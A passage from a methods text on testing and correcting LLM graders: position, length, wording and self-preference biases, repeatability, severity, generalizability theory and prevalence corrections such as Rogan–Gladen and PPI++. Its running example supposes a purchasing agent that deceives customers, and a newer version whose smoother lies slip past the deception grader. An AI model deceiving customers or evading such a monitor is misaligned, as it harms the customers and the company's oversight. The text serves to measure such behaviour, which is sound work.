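A test for position bias gives the grader the same two answers and instructions in both orders. The grader fails if its verdict follows the position rather than the answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models this way as part of a study with about 541,000 judgments. Since every pair appears in both orders, the answer shown first should win half the time. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and by 19.2 points with Qwen 3 8B.

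This is a net figure, so a grader that favors the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can score close to zero. GPT-4o-mini was off by only 4.7 points, yet it reversed its verdict on 12.7 percent of MT-Bench pairs and on 38 percent of pairs from a harder set with objectively correct answers. Testers should also report how often the grader reverses its verdict.

Some reversals are random inconsistency. If a grader picks a particular answer with probability *p* whatever the order, two independent verdicts will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4 percent of pairs across four families of open-weight models, and in 78.8 percent for Gemma 2. This kind of noise alone cannot produce rates above one half.

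The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and count a split verdict as a tie. This removes the effect of position but discards any real preference the grader had in those pairs. It helps to check first what causes the grader's false preferences. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both picked a winner nearly every time, so they look equally bad on a simple count. But Llama chose the same position in both orders in 58 pairs, while Qwen did so in 32 and chose the same answer in both orders in 27. Counting split verdicts as ties would remove almost all of Llama's false preferences but leave nearly half of Qwen's.

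### Changes of length and style

To test for length bias, the tester pads one answer with harmless text without changing its content. The grader fails if its verdict moves toward the padded answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the very small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several MiniMax models. By contrast, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers. The correlation stayed below 0.011 for all 21 models.

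The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Norman and colleagues did not alter the answers, so their correlation combines any bias toward length with any differences in quality that accompany length. Padding isolates the effect of length. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of instructions and warn against generalizing from it. Length bias seems to be a smaller problem than it was a few years ago, but an exam board would be wise to test for it by padding some of its own essays.

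The same method works for style. The company with the purchasing agent could rewrite some messages in a more formal tone without changing any facts, and the deception labels should stay the same. Extra material shown beside the answers can also affect the grader's judgments. Usami and colleagues showed graders two equally correct programs, with and without a faulty third program that the instructions said could not win. Qwen3.8 called a tie every time without the third program and 86 percent of the time with it. Showing an extra correct program, however, helped the same model tell a correct program from a faulty one.

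### Reworded instructions

The tester keeps the items the same and rewords the instructions several ways without changing their meaning. The grader fails if its scores shift by more than is acceptable for the decision. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports a test with 48 wordings, 40 items, both orders and four repeats of each combination. Wording had a measurable effect on both graders, and the effect appeared again with 24 new wordings that varied the layout and tone.

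The wording of the instructions can also change a grader's position bias. Usami and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, when given neutral instructions, picked the better answer in 87 percent of tasks with the answers in one order and 78 percent in the other. With strict instructions, the figures were 46 and 72 percent. The result of a position test may therefore not hold if the wording changes.

Testing two or three wordings is not enough to measure how much wording affects scores. Zhu simulated 200 studies with three wordings each. In one scenario, the estimated variance due to wording averaged 0.177, but its standard deviation across studies was 0.183, so a single study could easily have missed the effect or estimated it at twice its size. The simulated grader always gave the same score for the same wording, so repeating the call with one wording would have made it look perfectly reliable.

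### Repeated calls

To measure repeatability, the tester gives the grader the same input several times under the same settings. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, with caching switched off so that the software cannot return a stored answer. A grader fails if its readings change, but passing proves very little, because a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the 16 models tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest (0.992), but it also had the largest position bias.

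As explained earlier, averaging several calls reduces only random error. For an average of *k* calls:

average squared error = *R* + *V*/*k*

*R* is the average squared error that repeats on every call, and *V* is the variance between calls. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, averaged over three calls, had a typical error of 210 points out of 1,000. The variance between calls, averaged over all the models, was 1,877, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 43 points. From these figures, the typical error is about 213 points for one call and 210 for three, and it cannot fall below about 209 however many calls are averaged. Some of those 209 points reflect noise in the human scores, which more calls cannot remove either.

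Taking a majority vote also adds little when the votes share the same errors. If a grader is right 80 percent of the time, five independent votes would raise its accuracy to 94 percent, but with an error correlation of 0.95, accuracy stays at 80 percent. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one test set and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five. Mixed panels were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

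Repeatability also depends partly on a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Sunkavalli found that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38 and 100 percent of the variance between calls, depending on the model. The models' average harshness changed by at most 9 points.

### Answers from the grader's own family

A company may well use the same developer's models to run its agent and to grade it. To test for favoritism, the tester keeps the answers fixed and changes the grader. A grader fails if it rates answers from its own model family more favorably than unrelated graders do.

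Comparing how one grader treats different model families instead would confuse favoritism with quality. Awuni and colleagues had models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi families judge answers from all four, but no model judged its own outputs. The table shows how often answers from two of the families won, counting a tie as half a win.

| | Qwen's answers | Yi's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with the same family's grader | 62.0% | 49.7% |
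| That grader's average for other families' answers | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Apparent favoritism | 16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Win rate with the other families' graders | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Favoritism with the answers held fixed | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |

With the answers held fixed, all four model families favored their own, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Without this control, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair, but only because Qwen's answers were better. One likely reason for the favoritism is familiarity, since graders could predict text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 percent, although that does not prove familiarity is the cause.

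If familiarity causes the bias, hiding the author's name should do little to reduce it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. The Qwen grader ranked Qwen's answers first in fewer than 1 percent of its judgments, but it still ranked them higher than outside graders did.

A grader can also appear to favor its own answers because the problems are hard. If it could not solve a problem, it may be unable to tell which answer is wrong and may pick its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and comparing the results. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favored its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35 percent, but subtracting its support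 for other models' wrong answers left only 6.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 30 percent to below zero. Only about half of the earlier findings that the paper rechecked remained statistically significant.

Graders can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested graders on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from an unrelated model. Overall, 97 percent of its verdicts were correct, so this ratio compares two small error rates. On the text criteria, 11 of 12 graders favored their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference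 shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Not every study finds favoritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested whether graders reported lower failure rates for their own model family than for others. It found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone. Differences in model quality can distort this comparison in either direction, but the size of the effect clearly varies, so an institution should measure it for its own grader.

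### Severity, halo and new versions

A grader that ignores everything irrelevant can still use the scale differently from human examiners. Sunkavalli tested 12 models for such differences on the Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English ones, 2,377 essays in total. Each model scored each essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't score the English essays because it had become unavailable. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting any data. The model calls cost about $460.

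The 219-point range in severity on the Brazilian essays ran from Llama 3.3 70B, which was 30 points more lenient than the human reference, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 189 points harsher. Severity also varied with essay quality on three of the four English sets. The models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of those sets, and harsher on weak ones in the third. Adding a constant to every score will not correct this kind of error.

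Halo is harder to measure, because a good writer really does tend to score well on every criterion. Sunkavalli first removed the part of each sub-score that the essay's overall quality, the criterion's difficulty and the grader's severity could explain. Any correlation that remained between sub-scores counted as halo. The models averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, and human raters averaged 0.15 on two of the English sets, which suggests that models are worse. But the essays and criteria were different. When the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the comparison came out the other way:

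| | Median model | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open because the result depends so much on the method. But scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo of six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

The study also compared older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

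| Change of model | Shift in scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points harsher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points harsher |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points harsher |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. They went in different directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so nobody could have predicted them from the previous update. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its average would fall by 133 points with no change in its students.

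Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. The first was that updates would change severity but not agreement with the human scores, so a school monitoring only agreement would notice nothing. Agreement changed measurably in four of the five cases. The second was that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest swap was a difference of 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce up to 0.107. The test could have missed smaller effects. On this evidence, severity matters a great deal for a pass mark but has no proven effect on which grader to choose.

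Calibrating against human-scored essays can correct much of the severity. Subtracting each model's average offset, estimated from 100 such essays, reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 to 160 points, and using only 10 essays reduced it to 167. With Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of essays wrongly failed, judged against the human scores, from 56 to 10 percent but raised the share wrongly passed from 1 to 16 percent. The corrected grader still misjudged about a quarter of all essays because subtracting an average does not remove disagreement about individual essays.

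### Statistics that need no labels

Human scores are expensive, so it is tempting to judge a grader by a statistic that needs only its readings. The reliability coefficient KR-20 is one of these. As described earlier, Zhu got almost the same value from a model's verdicts as from error-free ones. The reason lies in how the coefficient divides up the data. With one grader and one wording, each verdict can only be split into three parts:

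verdict = effect of the answer + effect of the checklist line + remainder

If the grader is too generous to one answer on several lines, that answer looks better, and if it misreads the same line in every answer, that line looks easier. Its other mistakes go into the remainder, along with the ordinary unevenness of the answers. No part consists only of the grader's errors, so its error rate can't be calculated from these parts.

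Grading errors do not necessarily lower KR-20. It would have averaged 0.470 if the model's errors had been random, but the errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it to 0.522. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 for a grader with a 10 percent error rate and 0.457 for a grader with a 20 percent error rate whose set of answers varied more in quality.

Statistics about pass marks can mislead in the same way. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8 percent of answers. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates the accuracy of such decisions from the scores alone, was 81.2 percent for the model and 78.1 percent for the error-free verdicts, so it ranks a flawed grader above a perfect one. The statistic treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and counts chance variation in which claims were sampled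 as error. That is useful for someone designing a test, but it does not measure how accurate the grader is.

To learn about the grader, a tester needs either correct labels or more than one grader or wording. Pairs of identical answers provide correct labels with little effort, because the correct label is always a tie. A team with correct labels for only some items can compute the same statistic on those labels to see what a perfect grader would have scored.

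### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, is a method for varying the grader systematically. Several graders score the same items, under several wordings and more than once. The tester then divides the variance of the scores among its sources:

score = average + item + grader + wording + combinations of these + repeat

A combination such as item × grader means that a grader is unusually harsh or lenient on a particular item. Sunkavalli used one wording for this analysis of the Brazilian essays, so wording does not appear in the results:

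| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | 60.2% |
| Grader (severity) | 16.7% |
| Grader × essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Repeat | 7.8% |

An exam is meant to measure only the essay's share. The other shares show how far additional grading would reduce the error. Sunkavalli's figures imply that one call to one randomly chosen model gives a score with an error of about 98 points. Ten calls to that model reduce the error to 89 points, and one call to each of ten models reduces it to 31. These errors are measured against the average of all such models, so they exclude any bias that every model shares.

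The calculation treats the models as a random sample. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study with two human and seven AI raters, does the same. For a school that has already chosen its grader, however, severity is a fixed offset that the school can estimate and subtract.

Once the shares are known, a decision study predicts how precise a different design would be. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) did this for AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbot responses are safe. Three graders labeled 141 responses. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. The combination of wording and grader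 added 12.4 percent, and repeats added less than 0.5 percent. Compared with a single grader and wording, three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many gradings. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent and require 120 times as many gradings as the original design.

An evaluation that compares AI systems has an additional problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore treats the system, not the item, as the thing to measure. In the standard form of the theory, the error variance of a system's score relative to other systems is

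*V*(system × item)/*n*ᵢ + *V*(system × grader)/*n*₉ + *V*(rest)/(*n*ᵢ*n*₉)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of items and *n*₉ the number of graders. More items shrink the other two terms but leave the middle one untouched. Favoritism toward a model family belongs in that middle term. If a grader gives its own family an extra 7 points, it will do so on a hundred items or a million, and only other graders can dilute it.

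### Which test answers which question

| Question about the grader | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does it see differences that are not there? | Identical answers, with blank ones counted separately | Any verdict other than a tie |
| Does it notice real differences? | Items with known right answers, reported by type of task | Wrong choices, or too many ties |
| Can the software read its output? | Ordinary items, with every invalid output counted | More invalid outputs than the agreed limit |
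| Does position matter? | Both orders of every pair | Verdicts that follow the position |
| Does length or style matter? | Padded or restyled answers with the same content | Verdicts that change |
| Does the wording of the instructions matter? | Many equivalent wordings, same items | Scores or rankings that shift |
| Is it repeatable? | At least three identical calls, without caching | Readings that differ |
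| Does it favor its own model family? | The same answers judged by related and unrelated graders | More support from the related grader |
| Is it too harsh or too lenient? | Human scores for the same items, at several levels of quality | A consistent difference |
| Does a general impression affect its sub-scores? | Sub-scores compared with human ones on the same items and criteria | More leftover correlation than human raters show |
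| Does a new version behave like the old one? | Both versions on the same items | A shift in average score or in agreement with people |
| Would more items, graders, wordings or repeats help most? | A generalizability study followed by a decision study | A large share of variance from a source sampled only once |

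## Correcting the readings and stating their uncertainty

Once an institution knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the totals it publishes. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent runs its deception grader on 1,000 new transcripts, and the grader flags 80 of them, or 8 percent. Against the human reference, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. Given those error rates, the best estimate of the true deception rate is less than half the flagged rate.

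### Why the raw share is biased

The flagged transcripts are a mixture of deceptive ones that the grader caught and honest ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The grader would still flag about 5 percent of transcripts if the agent never deceived anyone, and only 85 percent if it deceived someone in every transcript. The raw share of flagged transcripts is therefore too high when deception is rare and too low when it is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of mistake cancel only when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 25 percent for this grader.

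A grader can agree closely with people and still produce a biased rate, as the earlier example of two equal kappas showed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader has 95 percent agreement, its rate can be off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions a grader would need more than 99 percent agreement to rank them reliably.

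A grader's errors can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model tested is right wherever the grader is right. A model then loses marks only when it correctly answers a question the grader gets wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for disease, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction. A tutorial, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

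observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the purchasing agent, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75 percent.

About 38 of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. The grader catches about 32 of them and also flags about 48 honest ones, so a flagged transcript has a 40 percent chance of being deceptive. The adjustment corrects the total number of deceptive transcripts but doesn't show which flags are wrong, which is a good reason for the context of use to rule out accusations about single transcripts.

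The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags honest and deceptive transcripts equally often. The formula fails when *J* is 0, and when *J* is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader had flagged only 4 percent of the transcripts, the corrected rate would be −1.25 percent. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that negative estimates are common in surveys of COVID-19 infection. A company that gets a negative estimate should report zero with an upper limit.

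The correction also works with more than two labels, using the labeled set to estimate how often the grader gives each label to items of each true category. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that avoided extreme recommendations when rating 1,000 papers. The true number of "weak accepts" was 250, but the raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 265. Every category needs enough labeled examples, so rare ones may need merging.

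### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The company knows the grader's error rates only from samples. Suppose its raters identified 200 deceptive transcripts, of which the grader caught 170, and 200 honest ones, of which it cleared 190. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* transcripts, *θ* is the corrected rate, *Se* is the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ deceptive transcripts, and *Sp* is the specificity estimated from *m*₀ honest ones. Each term is the variance of one input multiplied by the square of how much *θ* changes per unit change in that input.

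| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which transcripts the company graded | 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 | 0.0000736 | 25% |
| Specificity | 0.9625² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 200 | 0.0002200 | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 0.0375² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 200 | 0.0000009 | 0.3% |
| Total | | 0.0002945 | 100% |

Dividing the total by 0.80² gives 0.00046. The square root of this is the standard error, about 2.1 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is 3.75 ± 4.2 points and includes zero. A naive interval, which treats the grader as perfect, would be 8 ± 1.7 points, which is narrower but does not contain the corrected estimate.

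Specificity matters most because nearly all the transcripts are honest. If the real specificity were 0.92, false alarms alone would account for all 80 flags. Grading more transcripts would not help much, because even a million would leave the standard error at about 1.9 points.

The estimate of sensitivity adds little random error here, but bias in it can still make the corrected rate wrong. If the planted lies in the 200 deceptive transcripts were cruder than real ones, the grader might catch only 60 percent of real lies. At that sensitivity, the corrected rate should be 5.5 percent.

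The simple interval is also a rough approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed, which also relies on a normal approximation, performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each sample and slightly shifts the center. For the purchasing agent, this interval runs from 0 to 7.6 percent. In their simulations, with 10,000 repetitions at each true rate, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The naive interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the grader's errors canceled out.

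### Dividing the labeling effort

Splitting the 400 human labels equally wastes many of them on sensitivity. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot first, for instance 10 items of each true label, to get rough error rates. The remaining labels then bring the totals close to this ratio:

honest items / deceptive items = (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *Sp*) / (1 − *Se*))

For the purchasing agent, the ratio is 11.5 × √(0.05/0.15), or about 6.6, which means 348 honest transcripts and 52 deceptive ones. With the same number of labels, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval just excludes zero.

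Nobody knows a transcript's true label until a person has read it, so if 3.75 percent of transcripts are deceptive, raters would have to read more than 5,000 random transcripts to find 200 deceptive ones. A random sample of 400 would contain about 15 deceptive and 385 honest transcripts. This sample would work about as well as the recommended split because sensitivity matters so little here.

But if people are going to read 400 random transcripts anyway, the company could report what they find. The standard error would be 0.95 points, less than half that of the original correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader does better than people alone, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of items. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must be above about 0.85 for there to be any true rate at which the corrected grader does better.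 The company's grader would do better only if the true rate were between about 10 and 78 percent.

None of the seven graders tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, although stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The older GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. For rare behavior, a grader may therefore be more useful for finding suspicious transcripts than for estimating how many there are.

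### Prediction-powered inference

The company can also combine the human labels with the grader's readings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the grader's average by its average error on a random sample that people have labeled:

estimate = grader's rate on the unlabeled items − (grader's rate − people's rate, both on the labeled sample)

Suppose raters label 400 more transcripts, drawn at random from the same source as the first 1,000. They find 15 deceptive ones (3.75 percent), while the grader flags 32 (8 percent). The grader overstates the rate by 4.25 points, and subtracting this from 8 percent gives 3.75 percent. This correction does not require sensitivity or specificity. For scores, it means subtracting the grader's average severity, as Sunkavalli did with the essays. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians and regression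 coefficients.

If the grader is poor, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, on the grader's contribution:

estimate = people's rate on the labeled sample + λ × (grader's rate on the unlabeled items − grader's rate on the labeled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. The method uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.28 for the purchasing agent. The table compares the company's options using the published variance formulas.

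| Use of 400 human labels | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 deceptive and 200 honest | 2.15 | ± 4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 52 deceptive and 348 honest | 1.78 | ± 3.5 |
| Original prediction-powered inference, random sample | 1.43 | ± 2.8 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0.95 | ± 1.9 |
| PPI++, random sample | 0.84 | ± 1.6 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large random samples and an imperfect grader that does better than chance, PPI++ is always more precise than the original method, which in turn is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using people's votes for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The 90 percent intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with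 Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to rule out almost nothing. In several cases, the naive interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

### How many human labels are enough

The number of labels that a grader can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its readings and people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from *n**, the number of labels that a study would need if it used only people. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number needed alongside *N* AI readings is

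*n* = *n** (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² *n**/*N*)

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human labels without AI readings, and its grader has ρ² = 0.7. With 2,000 AI readings, the study needs only 65 human labels, but more readings can never reduce that number below 60. The purchasing agent's grader has a ρ² of only about 0.31, so it can save at most about 31 percent of the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planners who treat AI readings as human labels will choose samples that are too small.

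Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the grader's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Graders therefore save the least human labeling on the newest models, which may well be better than any available grader.

It also helps to collect more of the labels where the grader predicts people's judgments poorly. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best division needs 94 labels, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, while another valid division needs 195. But the largest saving Kim reports over sampling both groups at the same rate is 12.9 percent.

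The company could apply this idea by having people read all 80 flagged transcripts and a random 320 of the other 920. Each of the 320 would represent almost three unflagged transcripts. By a rough calculation, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, lower than for any option in the table. The raters would also confirm about 32 cases of deception, which would settle whether the rate is above zero.

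### Which assumptions the company can defend

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on labeled and unlabeled items, but it allows the proportion of deception to differ between the two sets. Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the grader's errors, but its basic form requires the labeled items to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabeled ones.

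Correcting with the wrong kind of sample can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the company applied the original prediction-powered method to its set of 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts. The grader flags 45 percent of that set, while people label 50 percent of it deceptive. The method would correct for this 5-point gap by raising the estimate for the new transcripts from 8 to 13 percent, more than three times the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same labels. Lee and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations that varied the proportion of correct answers in the labeled set, in which only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

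Rogan–Gladen will give the wrong answer if real lies are harder to spot than those in the labeled set. Labeling a fresh random sample would reveal the problem, and a company that can do so should probably use PPI++. An institution that has to rely on an older reference set needs Rogan–Gladen and some evidence that the error rates still apply. If errors depend on a known feature such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long responses separately and combining the results.

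A correction fitted to a few new labels may work better than an old one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied corrections to graders' scores across eight subject areas, with 13 graders and 1,176 transfers from one area to another. A correction carried over from the old area did harm in 34 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for a different, simple correction fitted to 16 labels from the new area.

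### One calibration for several models

If the grader's error rates are the same for every model, the company can label transcripts from its current agent once and use those error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction for all later versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key.

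Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler estimated the graders' error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then applied those rates to both models' answers to the rest. The answer key showed which model was really better, and in biology it was Gemma 3.

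| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology (points, with 95% interval) | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw readings | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
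| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw comparison had the wrong sign largely because the graders' error rates differed between the two models. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. The shared correction made the error larger. It assumes that a grader has the same error rates on both models, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. When *J* is between 0 and 1, this enlarges the difference but cannot change its sign. For Mistral Large, *J* on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so the difference went from −12.7 to about −33.

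The interval excludes zero because it reflects only the uncertainty from sampling questions and labels, not the possibility that Qwen's error rates are wrong for Gemma 3.

Fiedler also gives a formula for the bias that borrowed error rates cause:

bias = [true rate × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (difference in specificity)] / *J*

Each difference is the new model's value minus the old model's, and *J* is the old model's value. Suppose a new version of the purchasing agent deceives customers in 5 percent of transcripts, compared with 3.75 percent for the old one, but phrases its lies so smoothly that the grader catches only 60 percent of them. The grader flags 7.75 percent of the new transcripts, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 3.4 percent. The company would wrongly conclude that the new version is more honest. A drug trial can go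 wrong in the same way if the grader's errors differ between the treatment and control groups.

To detect such problems, Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology, *J* was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen with one grader and 0.35 lower with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still failed. Gemma 3 led by 0.3 points, yet the correction put it 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. An interval for the difference in *J* that includes zero therefore does not show that a shared correction is safe.

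The company needs at least some labels from every version to run this check, and collecting them reduces the saving. Even separate labels cannot make up for a very poor grader. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at almost three times the true size, and Fiedler advises seriously doubting any estimate in such a case.

### What a published reading should state

Fiedler's checklist for reports covers the quantity estimated, the correction, the labels used to make it, the grader's error rates and the meaning of the interval. The table fills in each item for the purchasing agent. It also adds the raw count and the grader's configuration, which readers need to repeat the calculation.

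| Item | Statement for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Quantity and materials | Share of complete English purchase transcripts in which this version deceives the customer, as the context of use defines it |
| Grader | Model version, prompt, settings and parser |
| Raw reading | 80 of 1,000 transcripts flagged (8.0%) |
| Human labels | 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts from this version; how the company found them, who labeled them and how they settled disagreements |
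| Sensitivity | 170 of 200 (85%; 95% interval 79 to 89%) |
| Specificity | 190 of 200 (95%; 95% interval 91 to 97%) |
| Correction and result | Rogan–Gladen, 3.75% |
| 95% interval | 0 to 7.6%, by the adjusted method |
| What the interval covers | Sampling of the transcripts and of the human labels |
| What it leaves out | Mistakes in the human labels; any difference in the grader's error rates between the labeled and the new transcripts |

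A comparison of two versions also needs the error rates for each version, the difference in *J* with its interval, and a statement of whether the versions shared a calibration. If both versions handled the same purchases, the analysis should keep the results paired. From the figures in the table, the company could say that the deception rate is probably below 8 percent, but not that it has measured a rate of 8 percent or even shown that the rate is above zero.

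## Checking that the reading predicts the outcome that matters

A corrected reading can be accurate and still be a poor basis for a decision. Institutions often rely on a reading because it is available sooner, or costs less to obtain, than the outcome they care about. Medicine calls such a substitute a surrogate endpoint, and one of the best-known failures of a surrogate endpoint happened even though the measurement was correct.

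### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

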